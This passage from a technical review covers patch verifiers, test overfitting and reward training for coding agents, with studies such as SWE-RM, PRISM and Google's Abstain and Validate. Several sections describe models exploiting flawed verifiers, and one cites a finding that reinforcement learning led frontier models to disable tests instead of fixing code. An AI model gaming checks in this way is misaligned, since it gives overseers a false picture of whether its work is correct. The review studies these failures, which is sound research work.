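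With the agent model MiniMax-M2.7, the verifier triggered requests for alternatives at only 3.4% of steps. It raised the share of issues resolved from 75.5% to 77.2% and increased the cost by 9%, excluding the cost of running the small verifier. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share rose from 72.6% to 74.3% and the cost increased by 13%.

Both gains are about 1.7 points, somewhat larger than the variation of 0.5 to 1.4 points between repeated runs. Zou and colleagues tuned the MiniMax threshold on 202 of the benchmark's 500 issues, so the DeepSeek result, which used a fixed threshold, is more reliable evidence. An untrained version of the small model reached 76.9% with MiniMax, so training contributed little to the accuracy gain, although it did reduce the cost. Having MiniMax judge its own proposals at every step more than tripled the cost and gave no improvement.

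Zou and colleagues also tried choosing among three complete runs, with the agent's own model as the judge. The next table compares the results with those of the earlier experiments. Its last column shows how much of the gap between a single attempt and a perfect choice the verifier closed.

| Verifier | Agent model and date | k | One attempt | Best@k | Pass@k | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
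| SWE-Gym | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, December 2024 | 16 | 20.6% | 32.0% | 42.8% | 51% |
| R2E-Gym hybrid | R2E-Gym-32B, April 2025 | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% | 55% |
| Agentic Rubrics | Qwen3-32B, January 2026 | 16 | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% | 63% |
| Agentic Rubrics | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, January 2026 | 16 | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% | 56% |
| The agent's own model | MiniMax-M2.7, October 2026 | 3 | 75.5% | 75.9% | 82.2% | 6% |
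| The agent's own model | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, October 2026 | 3 | 72.6% | 74.3% | 80.6% | 21% |

The last two rows show that a verifier can improve results less when the agent is stronger. For MiniMax, choosing among three runs cost 3.5 times as much as a single run and added 0.4 points, and a perfect choice would have added only 6.7. Both rows use fewer attempts and a different kind of verifier, so they don't prove that choosing gets harder as agents improve.

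Better verifiers may be unable to close all of that remaining gap. OpenAI audited issues that its o3 model solved inconsistently and found many tests that require implementation details missing from the issue. If only one of two patches happens to include such a detail, a verifier given only the issue, the code and the patches may have no good basis for choosing the one that passes.

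## What happens when a model is trained or refined against an assessor

The recall rates in earlier sections describe how an assessor handles a fixed collection of patches, and they can change once a system uses the assessor's verdicts to decide which patches to write next. Suppose an assessor's only weakness is that it accepts patches that return a constant, and that such patches make up 1% of the collection used to test it. Its measured false-acceptance rate will be low. But a model that revises its `clamp` patch until the assessor accepts it, or that earns a reward for every acceptance, may return a constant in far more than 1% of its patches. Optimisation pressure is this tendency of search, selection or training to favour whatever an imperfect assessor wrongly accepts.

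### Sampling until a patch passes

The simplest way to use an assessor is to generate patches until it accepts one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that there is a limit to how well this works. Extra independent attempts make it more likely that the assessor will accept at least one patch, but they don't make the accepted patch more likely to be right, as with the 26 attempts in the previous section's example.

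The experiments tested models on writing short Python functions from the benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, not on repairing programs. A solution was accepted if it passed the benchmark's original tests, and an accepted solution counted as correct if it also passed a much larger test suite. Weaker models' accepted solutions were wrong more often. For some models, even unlimited attempts could not match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

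When tasks vary in difficulty, extra attempts can also lower the share of accepted solutions that are right. Suppose 500 of 1,000 issues are easy and the rest are hard. Each attempt at an easy issue has a 50% chance of producing a correct patch that passes and a 1% chance of producing a wrong patch that passes. For a hard issue, the chances are 1% and 4%. The table shows the expected results.

| Attempts allowed per issue | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Correct minus wrong |
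|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 25 | 230 |
| 5 | 499 | 100 | 399 |
| Unlimited | 590 | 410 | 180 |

Precision stays at 98% for an easy issue and 20% for a hard one. But most easy issues get an accepted patch in the first few attempts, so later acceptances come mainly from hard ones, and the overall share of wrong patches rises from 9% to 41%. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is five attempts.

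Stroebl and colleagues saw the same pattern in their data. When the penalty for a wrong solution was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models. The result varied with smaller penalties. Wrong acceptances increased only slowly for the Code Llama models, so they could use many more attempts.

Older repair tools show a related effect. Wu and colleagues describe Long and Rinard's experiments on two of them, SPR and Prophet, in which incorrect patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the tools try more kinds of edit could reduce the number of correct repairs if they stopped at an early patch that passed the tests.

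Changing the model that writes the solutions also changes how well a check works. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often. This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result, because the share of accepted answers that are wrong also depends on how often the model is wrong in the first place. Suppose a weak model is right 20% of the time and 10% of its wrong answers pass, while a strong model is right 80% of the time and 20% of its wrong answers pass. If every right answer passes, 29% of the weak model's accepted answers are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's.

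The paper therefore recommends remeasuring a verifier's error rates whenever the generator changes. It also cautions against relying on a majority vote of language model judges. If the judges miss the same kinds of errors, adding more of them can make the vote more likely to accept a wrong answer.

### Revising a patch until it passes

Many coding agents revise a rejected patch instead of starting again. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues measured the effect of this revision in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), using TDD-Bench Verified, a set of 449 issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue text. If the patch failed the test, a language model looked at the results, chose either the patch or the test, and revised it. This could repeat for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests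 on the final patch.

| Model | Stage | Patches that passed the generated test | Of these, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before refinement | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After refinement | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | Before refinement | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After refinement | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, refinement got 22 more patches to pass the generated tests, but 14 of Claude's and 13 of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. Claude's other eight patches amounted to a net gain of five issues, because one of the eight issues already had a working patch before refinement, and refinement broke the patches for two other issues.

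In one example from Django, the admin site displayed JSON data in Python's notation, with the wrong kind of quotation marks. The generated test checked only one small dictionary. The refined patch handled that dictionary correctly but displayed a blank placeholder for any value that JSON can't represent. The hidden test expected the site to display such values as ordinary text.

It isn't clear that seeing the test caused most of these failures. When Ahmed and colleagues did not show Claude the test and told it only whether its patch had passed, 13 of the 18 newly accepted patches failed the hidden tests. When they also withheld other debugging information, 8 of 14 failed. The samples are small, but they show no clear benefit from withholding the test. Some of the failures may be due to the issues being harder, since they used refinement only where the first patch had failed, and those issues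 are probably more difficult. Fresh attempts at the same issues might have been wrong almost as often, but the study did not include that comparison.

Better tests helped much more. When the models could refine their patches against the hidden tests, 13 of Claude's 223 passing patches and 22 of GPT-4o's 194 broke something that the project's older tests check.

### Using a verifier's scores as rewards

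A system that chooses among finished patches uses only the verifier's highest score. Reinforcement learning of the kind used to train RePaCA compares the scores of all attempts. The table shows two imaginary verifiers scoring four patches for `clamp`. The number in brackets is the score minus that verifier's average.

| Patch | Correct | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| `if x > hi: return hi` | Yes | 0.9 (+0.40) | 0.9 (+0.25) |
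| `return max(lo, min(x, hi))` | Yes | 0.8 (+0.30) | 0.2 (−0.45) |
| `if x > hi: return 10` | No | 0.2 (−0.30) | 0.8 (+0.15) |
| `if x > 10: return 10` | No | 0.1 (−0.40) | 0.7 (+0.05) |

Both verifiers would select the same correct patch. But training on Y's scores would encourage both wrong patches and discourage one of the correct ones.

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained two verifiers that were almost equally good at choosing among a coding agent's attempts on SWE-bench Verified, raising the share of resolved issues by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when they used the verifiers as rewards, the agent trained with verifier A improved steadily, while training with verifier B became unstable and eventually collapsed.

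They used two more measures to look for the difference. The first was AUC, which here is the chance that a successful attempt scores higher than a failed one. In the `clamp` example, X has an AUC of 1 and Y has an AUC of 0.5. Verifier A's AUC was 0.095 higher than verifier B's.

The other measure is calibration. A verifier is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the attempts that it scores at 0.7 succeed. Shum and colleagues sorted the attempts into ten bins by score and calculated the expected calibration error:

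ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |success rate in bin m − average score in bin m|,

where nₘ is the number of attempts in bin m and n is the total. If a verifier scored 100 attempts at 0.9 and only 60 succeeded, its ECE would be 0.3. Verifier A was about three times better calibrated than verifier B.

The comparison doesn't show which of these properties caused the collapse. The two verifiers also had different training data: A's had two successful runs for every failed one, and B's had one successful run for every four failed ones. Poor calibration alone may not be enough to cause a collapse. Calibration errors matter when they favour some attempts over others, but a badly calibrated verifier that halved every score would train the agent in exactly the same way, because the training method subtracts the average reward of the attempts at an issue and divides by their spread.

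### How SWE-RM was built and what it added

SWE-RM, the final verifier, has 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active at a time. It uses the same YES-or-NO design as SWE-Gym's verifier but was trained on about 100,000 usable runs, compared with 2,636. Three agent models produced the runs on tasks from several collections, and the tasks' tests determined the labels. Shum and colleagues used two successful runs for every failed one and removed tasks that no run had solved, because their tests might be unfair.

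SWE-RM can read up to 256,000 tokens. In the paper's tests, a verifier with the 32,000-token limit of earlier ones could score only 12.5% of the runs.

More training data improved both the verifiers' calibration and their choice of patches. A verifier trained on 500 runs had an expected calibration error of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes chose worse patches as the number of attempts grew, since one wrong patch with a very high score can be chosen over a correct one.

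The mix of successes and failures in the verifier's training data affected calibration far more than selection. On attempts by the agent model Qwen3-Coder-Flash, changing the mix from 2:1 to 1:8 raised the expected calibration error from 0.080 to 0.349, but the share of issues resolved by the chosen attempts fell only from 62.0% to 60.2%. A verifier trained mostly on failures probably predicts failure too often. If so, its calibration will drift during reinforcement learning as the agent improves and its success rate changes.

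With 32 attempts to choose from, SWE-RM raised the share of issues resolved by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a stronger agent model, from 67.0% to 74.6%. SWE-Gym's older verifier reached 65.4% on the same attempts, which is below the 67.0% from a single attempt. The older verifier can read less text at once, which probably explains part of the difference.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues combined SWE-RM's score s, which lies between 0 and 1, with the test results. The reward was 1 + s if the patch passed the tests, s if it failed them, and s − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish. A passing patch therefore never received a lower reward than a failing one, and the score only affected how patches with the same test result ranked against each other. This limits the harm a bad score can do, but it also means that a correct patch rejected by the tests could not receive a higher reward than an overfitting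 patch that passed.

The agent trained with the combined reward resolved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. The next table gives results on other benchmarks, most of which involve fixing issues. Terminal Bench covers a wider range of command-line tasks.

| Reward used in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
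|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4% | 35.7% | 20.0% | 32.5% |
| SWE-RM only | 20.4% | 33.0% | 18.8% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 20.0% | 33.3% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| A poorly calibrated verifier | 12.0% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% |

SWE-RM alone did about as well as tests alone. The paper reports that the poorly calibrated verifier was similar to SWE-RM at selection, but it gave far worse results as a reward. That verifier was trained on only 5,000 runs and also had a lower AUC, so calibration may not be the only reason for the gap.

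These are repair results, but success again means passing the benchmark's tests. The three-point gain on SWE-bench Verified means the agent's patches passed the tests on 15 more issues. It doesn't show whether the agent wrote fewer overfitting patches.

### Training on tests that miss some errors

A test suite makes the same mistake every time. The three `clamp` tests always accept the patch that returns 10, so it earns the same reward as the correct patch. Random errors are less harmful. If noise reversed 15% of verdicts, a correct patch would earn 0.85 on average and a wrong one 0.15, so training would still favour the correct patch.

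Experiments summarised in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* fit this reasoning. Plesner and colleagues found that reinforcement learning tolerated random errors in up to 15% of verdicts with little loss. Egashira and colleagues found that, in arithmetic tasks, verifiers that consistently accepted certain wrong answers could make training stall or collapse, and that the outcome depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

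Zhang tested how the errors of a real test suite affect a model trained against it. The task was to write short Python functions from MBPP, not repair programs. Zhang trained some models against the original tests, about three per task, and others against a separate set of about 105 tests per task, keeping everything else the same. The main experiment used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and ran for 400 training steps with each of five random seeds. Zhang preregistered the main analysis (fixed it in advance) and repeated the experiment with two other small models.

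The original tests did reward wrong programs. About 15% of the programs that passed them failed the larger set. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen experiment and judged 47.6% to be truly wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. The others failed for reasons such as faulty tests or inputs that the task didn't allow. For the other two models, the shares judged truly wrong were 45% and 63%.

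The problem did not grow during training. In the Qwen experiment, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang later ran the other two models for 800 steps and again found no growth. This result is good evidence for one of the two models, but the test for the other would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

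The weaker tests also did little measurable harm on new tasks. On 292 tasks held out from training, models trained with the larger test set had a pass rate 0.20 points higher. The upper limit on the difference was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. But both groups improved by only about two points on average, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the gain.

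The wrong programs seem to come mostly from tendencies the models had before training, when they produced the same characteristic wrong outputs on most of the tasks where the errors persisted. The reward also did little to correct these tendencies. Suppose a model writes eight versions of `clamp`, of which three return `hi`, two return 10 and three fail the tests. All five passing versions get a reward of 1, which is 0.375 above the group's average, so training encourages them equally. In about 12% of the Qwen groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was wrong, so the reward went only to wrong programs.

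Because the errors were already there before training, Zhang could predict which tasks would produce wrong rewards. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. Tasks with higher counts tended to produce more wrong rewards during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Fixing the tests for 18 of the 250 training tasks would have removed about half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set.

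### When training makes the errors more common

Two papers from late 2026 help explain when accepted errors spread. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a model trained on the verdicts of an automatic check that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. They divide answers into correct (G), wrong but accepted (H) and rejected (N). For each group, let s be the direction of change in the model's parameters that most increases the logarithm of the group's probability. If q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, training increases q when

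(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q |s_H − s_G|² > 0.

The second term is never negative, and it grows with q if the directions stay the same, so errors that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers, and negative if those changes favour correct answers over accepted errors.

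For a model with one adjustable number for each of three possible answers, the first term of the condition is −1 and the second is 2q, so q increases whenever more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. Suppose such a model returns the wrong value, 10, in 30% of its `clamp` patches and the correct value, `hi`, in 20%, and the rest fail. Both passing versions earn the same reward, but the model writes the wrong one more often, so training reinforces it more and its lead grows. If the two percentages were reversed, the correct version's lead would grow instead.

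This may help explain why Zhang saw no growth, since accepted errors were well below half overall. However, the simple rule is only a rough guide, because accepted errors were above half on some tasks and a real model's answers share parameters.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with a correct ending but errors earlier on. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of answers on new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had deliberately built an easy shortcut into the task, and they had first taught the model to give correct answers and wrong answers that pass the check equally often. The result therefore can't be used to estimate how often training goes this badly wrong.

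Moya and colleagues prove that the training record, including a rising reward, is the same whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so a monitor that uses only that record can't detect this failure, but independent checks can. In the digit task, correcting each update with the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and using the true labels of all of them raised it to 97.2%. For program repair, those labels would have to come from stronger tests or careful review, and mistakes in them would weaken the correction.

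*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of verifier error. To explain why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request, the models had to name the facts that determined the decision. The policies were small enough for a computer to work out the exact reasons, so the researchers could track the true quality of every explanation while training the models on a flawed score.

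The type of flaw made a large difference:

- **A score that was too generous.** One verifier checked whether the named facts were enough to determine the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The models learned to list more facts than necessary. The verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. With the exact score as the reward, the true score rose to 0.871.
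- **A score that ignored the explanation.** Another verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision. Almost every answer soon earned full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.
- **Random errors.** These weakened the training signal, but the models did not learn to exploit them.
- **Errors that kept the ranking intact.** These did no harm.

Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier ranked the worse of two explanations higher and whether its scores were too high on average. These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted which kind of problem would occur but did not reliably predict how severe the damage would be. The verifier that ignored irrelevant facts did harm in all ten repeat runs, and clear harm in seven, but the amount varied.

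None of these experiments trained a repair agent, but comparing them suggests why their results differed. In the digit and access-control tasks, a single habit was rewarded on nearly every prompt, so the model could learn it once and reuse it. The errors in Zhang's experiment were mostly specific to one task, so a model that learned to return 10 from `clamp` would gain nothing from it when writing a different function.

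Repair agents may face two kinds of error in testing. A missing test usually rewards a wrong patch for one issue, while a weakness in how the tests run can reward the same trick on many issues. As an example of the second kind, Ahmed and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and colleagues that reinforcement learning on repository-level coding tasks could lead frontier models to disable tests instead of fixing the code.

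## Filtering patches before people review or merge them

A team that uses a repair tool has to decide what to do with each patch that passes the tests. Suppose that merging a correct patch is worth B and merging a wrong one costs L, both in hours of developers' time. If p is the probability that a particular patch is correct, merging it gains pB − (1 − p)L on average, and discarding it gains nothing. Merging is therefore the better choice when

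p > L / (L + B).

If a correct patch saves four hours and a wrong one takes an hour to undo, accepting the patch saves time on average when its probability of being correct is above 1/5, or 20%. In a billing system, where a wrong patch wastes 100 hours, that threshold rises to 100/104, or about 96%.

The odds that an accepted patch is correct must be at least L/B, which is 25 to 1 for the billing system. If half of the incoming patches are correct, an assessor would have to improve the odds by a factor of 25. LLM4PatchCorrect had the highest factor in the realistic comparison by Williams and colleagues, at 3.5.

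The rule also needs calibrated scores. Suppose an assessor gives a set of patches a score of 0.97, but only 80% of them are correct. That score implies that merging them into the billing system gains the team an average of 0.9 hours per patch, but the team actually loses an average of 16.8 hours per patch.

A team can also have a person review the patch. If a review costs C and the reviewer always judges correctly, reviewing gains pB − C. That is better than discarding the patch when p exceeds C/B, and better than merging it unread when p is below 1 − C/L. With half-hour reviews, the best choices are:

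| Choice | Mistake costs 1 hour | Mistake costs 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | p below 12.5% | p below 12.5% |
| Review | 12.5% to 50% | 12.5% to 99.5% |
| Merge without review | above 50% | above 99.5% |

An assessor needs to be able to abstain, as well as accept or reject, so that uncertain cases can be sent for review. Wu and colleagues similarly advise repair pipelines to keep uncertain verdicts as a separate category. They also recommend reporting the resources the checks use and how many valid patches pass them.

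### PRISM: protecting the correct patches

A filter that rejects the only correct patch for a bug leaves the bug unfixed. Song and Oh (2025), in *Enhancing APR with PRISM*, built a filter for Java designed to avoid this. They illustrate the difficulty with two patches that both change `!= null` to `== null`. TBar's patch for Chart-1 is correct, because the old code returned early when there was data and crashed when there was none. jMutRepair's patch for Chart-25 is wrong, because the patched method crashes when an object is missing and returns nothing otherwise.

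ODS rejected both patches, probably because the edits look alike. PATCH-SIM rejected the correct patch because it makes passing tests take a different branch. PATCH-SIM also rejected some developer fixes because of this kind of change.

PRISM uses static analysis, which estimates a program's possible behavior without running it. It follows the possible paths through the code, repeating loops only up to a fixed limit, and checks 11 properties. These include which variables the program uses, which values a method's result can come from, which methods always return the same value, and where a missing object would cause a crash. PRISM then records whether the patch adds, removes or preserves each property. It also makes finer distinctions, such as between parameters and local variables, for a total of 66 yes-or-no features.

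These features could separate the two `clamp` patches. In the buggy version, the result comes from `x` or `lo`. The correct patch adds `hi` as a source, while the overfitting patch uses `hi` only in a condition. PRISM would still have to learn that this difference matters.

The method learns a logical formula, such as "(A and B) or (C and not D)", that describes correct patches. It searches for the formula that rejects the most overfitting patches in the training data while accepting at least a chosen share of the correct ones. Ordinary training for accuracy sets no such minimum, so it can produce a classifier that rejects correct patches when they are rare. During the search, adding a condition with "and" makes the formula stricter. When this stops improving the formula, the search adds an alternative with "or", which lets more patches through.

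Song and Oh tested PRISM on 1,829 labelled patches, 522 of them correct, always training it on projects other than the one being tested. While keeping 90% of the correct patches, PRISM rejected 451 of the 1,307 overfitting ones (35%). A random forest rejected 339 with the same features and 265 with the features from ODS. Both the features and the learning method therefore helped, but a patch's odds of being correct rose by a factor of only 1.4 when PRISM accepted it. Developers probably wrote most of the correct patches, because Song and Oh added 388 correct patches to balance the set, one for each Defects4J bug in their experiments.

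### What filtering did to ten repair tools

The other main experiment used only patches from repair tools. Song and Oh ran TBar and AlphaRepair, which uses a language model, for up to five hours on each of 388 bugs. They added published patches from eight other tools, for a total of 589 correct patches and 1,348 overfitting ones. The filters removed some of each tool's patches and left the rest in the order the tool had generated them. Shibboleth reordered the patches instead.

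The table adds up the results for all ten tools, so a bug that three tools repaired counts three times.

| Filter | Repairs with a correct patch first | Repairs with any correct patch left | Overfitting patches left | Patches read to reach the first correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 176 | 213 | 1,348 | 609 |
| PRISM | 185 | 213 | 1,019 | 537 |
| Hand-written rules | 174 | 200 | 707 | 286 |
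| Shibboleth | 152 | 213 | 1,348 | 555 |
| PATCH-SIM | 127 | 156 | 1,125 | 490 |
| ODS | 58 | 69 | 277 | 100 |

PRISM was the only filter that put a correct patch first more often than the repair tools did on their own. A user who looked only at the first patch would have lost 24 repairs with Shibboleth, 49 with PATCH-SIM and 118 with ODS. ODS's low reading count is misleading because the last column appears to cover only repairs that still have a correct patch.

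PRISM discarded seven correct patches, but it kept another correct patch for each of those bugs. For Closure-126, it rejected a patch that left a variable unused and kept one that deleted the whole block. PRISM lost no repairs partly because it was tuned that way. Song and Oh set the 90% floor because it removed the most overfitting patches without reducing the number of repairs, and they don't mention using separate data to choose it.

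The hand-written rules deserve more attention than the paper gives them. They are based on common faults that PRISM found, such as leaving a variable unused, making a method always return the same value, or removing an intended exception. Compared with PRISM, they lost 13 more repairs but saved 251 patch readings, about 19 for each lost repair. A team with little time for review might accept that tradeoff. But most of the saving came from AlphaRepair's patches, and the count leaves out the time spent reading patches for the 13 lost repairs. Song and Oh wrote the rules after studying formulas learned from the same benchmark, so the rules may do worse outside it.

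These results are compatible with the study by Williams and colleagues, in which random selection matched or beat most filters on most bugs. That study did not test PRISM, and both papers found that established filters discard too many correct patches. Filters also had little room to help in either study. In Song and Oh's experiment, a user read an average of 2.9 patches per repair without a filter and 2.5 with PRISM. Song and Oh compared PRISM with the order in which the tools generated the patches, so PRISM still needs to be tested against random selection.

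### Grouping patches by behaviour

A tool can also reduce the amount of reading without deciding which patches are correct. *Test-based Patch Clustering for Automatically-Generated Patches Assessment* describes xTestCluster, which works in four steps:

1. It uses EvoSuite and Randoop to generate tests from every patched version of the program.
2. It runs all the tests on all the patches.
3. It groups patches that fail the same tests with the same error messages.
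4. It shows the developer one patch from each group.

For `clamp`, the correct patch might produce a test asserting that `clamp(7, 0, 5)` returns 5, while the overfitting patch produces one asserting that it returns 10. Each patch fails the other's test, so they go into different groups. The developer sees the two results for the same call and can choose between them.

Tests can also put two correct patches in different groups. For `clamp(20, 10, 0)`, where the bounds are in the wrong order, the patch that adds a check for `hi` returns 0, but `return max(lo, min(x, hi))` returns 10. The developer then has one extra patch to review. Grouping a correct patch with a wrong one is worse, because the developer may see only the wrong one.

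The evaluation used 1,910 patches from 25 repair tools. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable patches, 139 bugs had at least two patches to compare. xTestCluster formed several groups for 68 of these bugs, and the number of patches to review fell by a median of 50%. For each of the other 71 bugs, it put all the patches in one group.

The paper reports that the groups completely separated correct patches from overfitting ones for 15 of 39 bugs (38%). That figure leaves out 26 bugs whose patches were all in one group. With those included, separation was complete for 15 of the 65 bugs that had both kinds of patch (23%). For the 26 bugs with a single group, a developer who saw one patch would have had no sign that the others differed.

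Choosing the shortest patch from a group that mixes correct and overfitting patches may work better than choosing at random. The shortest patches were all correct in 13 of the 27 mixed groups, and in eight more, correct and overfitting patches tied for shortest. Breaking those ties at random would bring the expected number of correct choices to about 18, compared with 13.5 for choosing at random from the whole group. The paper concludes that choosing the shortest patch is no better than random choice because it counts only the 13 groups where all the shortest patches were correct.

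### Abstaining and validating at Google

Google has tested two filters for a coding agent that repairs bugs in the company's internal code. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) describes both filters, one that runs before the agent starts and another that runs after it finishes.

The abstention filter uses a language model to predict from the bug report whether the agent is likely to succeed. The agent skips the bug if the predicted probability of success is below 0.5. The validation filter first discards patches that fail to build or break related tests. A model then writes a "fix specification" from the bug report and the original code, and a second model call judges the patch against that specification. The filter can use the yes-or-no verdict or keep only the patches with the highest confidence scores.

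In the largest experiment, an agent made 20 attempts to repair each of 174 bugs reported by people. A patch counted as a success if it passed a test the agent had not seen.

| Filters | Bugs with patches left | Success rate of a patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 11% |
| Abstention | 39 | 21% |
| Abstention and a "yes" verdict | 33 | 29% |
| Abstention and a score in the top quarter | 25 | 35% |
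| Abstention and a score in the top tenth | 12 | 53% |

The strictest setting raises the share of good patches from roughly one in ten to one in two, but the final figure covers only 12 bugs. The filters also discarded many good repairs. The agent had fixed 47 of the 174 bugs at least once, and the published rates imply that abstention skipped 30 of them. With validation alone, a working patch had a 54% chance of getting a "yes" and only a 16% chance of reaching the top tenth. Even a 53% success rate would justify merging without review only if a wrong patch did little more harm than a correct patch did good.

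Cambronero and colleagues note that the abstention model's probabilities may not be calibrated, and argue that ranking the bugs well is enough. That is true for a team with time to review a fixed number of patches, since it can start with the top-ranked bugs, but a decision to merge without review depends on the actual probability. Cambronero and colleagues leave the effort of review and the value of a fix to future work.

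The paper gives an example of a wrong patch that passed even the strictest validation. The fix requested in a bug report was to change a number format in one situation, but the agent changed it everywhere. The generated specification also failed to limit the change to that situation, so it gave the judge no basis for rejecting the patch.

Google also used the validation filter in a live deployment on crashes caused by missing objects. The system chose one patch per bug by majority vote and sent it to a code owner, who decided whether to submit it. Cambronero and colleagues later studied all the patches for 198 of these bugs, judging any that the owners had not reviewed. Of the patches that passed the build and test checks, 38% were acceptable. That share rose to 62% among the top tenth by score, but filtering by the yes-or-no verdict alone hardly improved it.

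The last experiment covered 50 bugs found by sanitizers, tools that detect faults such as memory errors while a program runs. Each bug came with a test that reproduced it. Half of the patches that passed that test were acceptable, and keeping only the top tenth raised the share to 62%. But a developer who read four random patches that passed the test had a 74% chance of finding an acceptable one, which was better than with the filter. Validation also had no clear benefit for the two most common types of bug, data races and uninitialised values.

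All three sets of bugs come from one company, and the experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro, which newer models have replaced. Cambronero and colleagues mention a patch critic in a repair system at Meta and suggest that abstention could complement it.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers judge a patch on more than whether it works. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how far their decisions differ from the test results in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them who or what had written each patch.

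The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so a rejection is a noisy sign that something is wrong. They would have merged between a third and a half of the AI patches that had passed the tests. To account for this noise, METR divided the acceptance rates for AI patches by 68%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

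This gap doesn't estimate overfitting, because maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, breaking other code, or being poorly written. A perfect correctness assessor would accept a patch that works but ignores the project's conventions, but the maintainer would still send it back. For a team using the acceptance rule, such a patch is worth less than B because somebody has to rewrite it first.

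The maintainers worked without the automatic checks they normally rely on, though METR told them the patches had passed tests. They may also have recognised some of the old human patches, which would have raised the 68%. The agents had one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suggests that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rates may differ for current agents.
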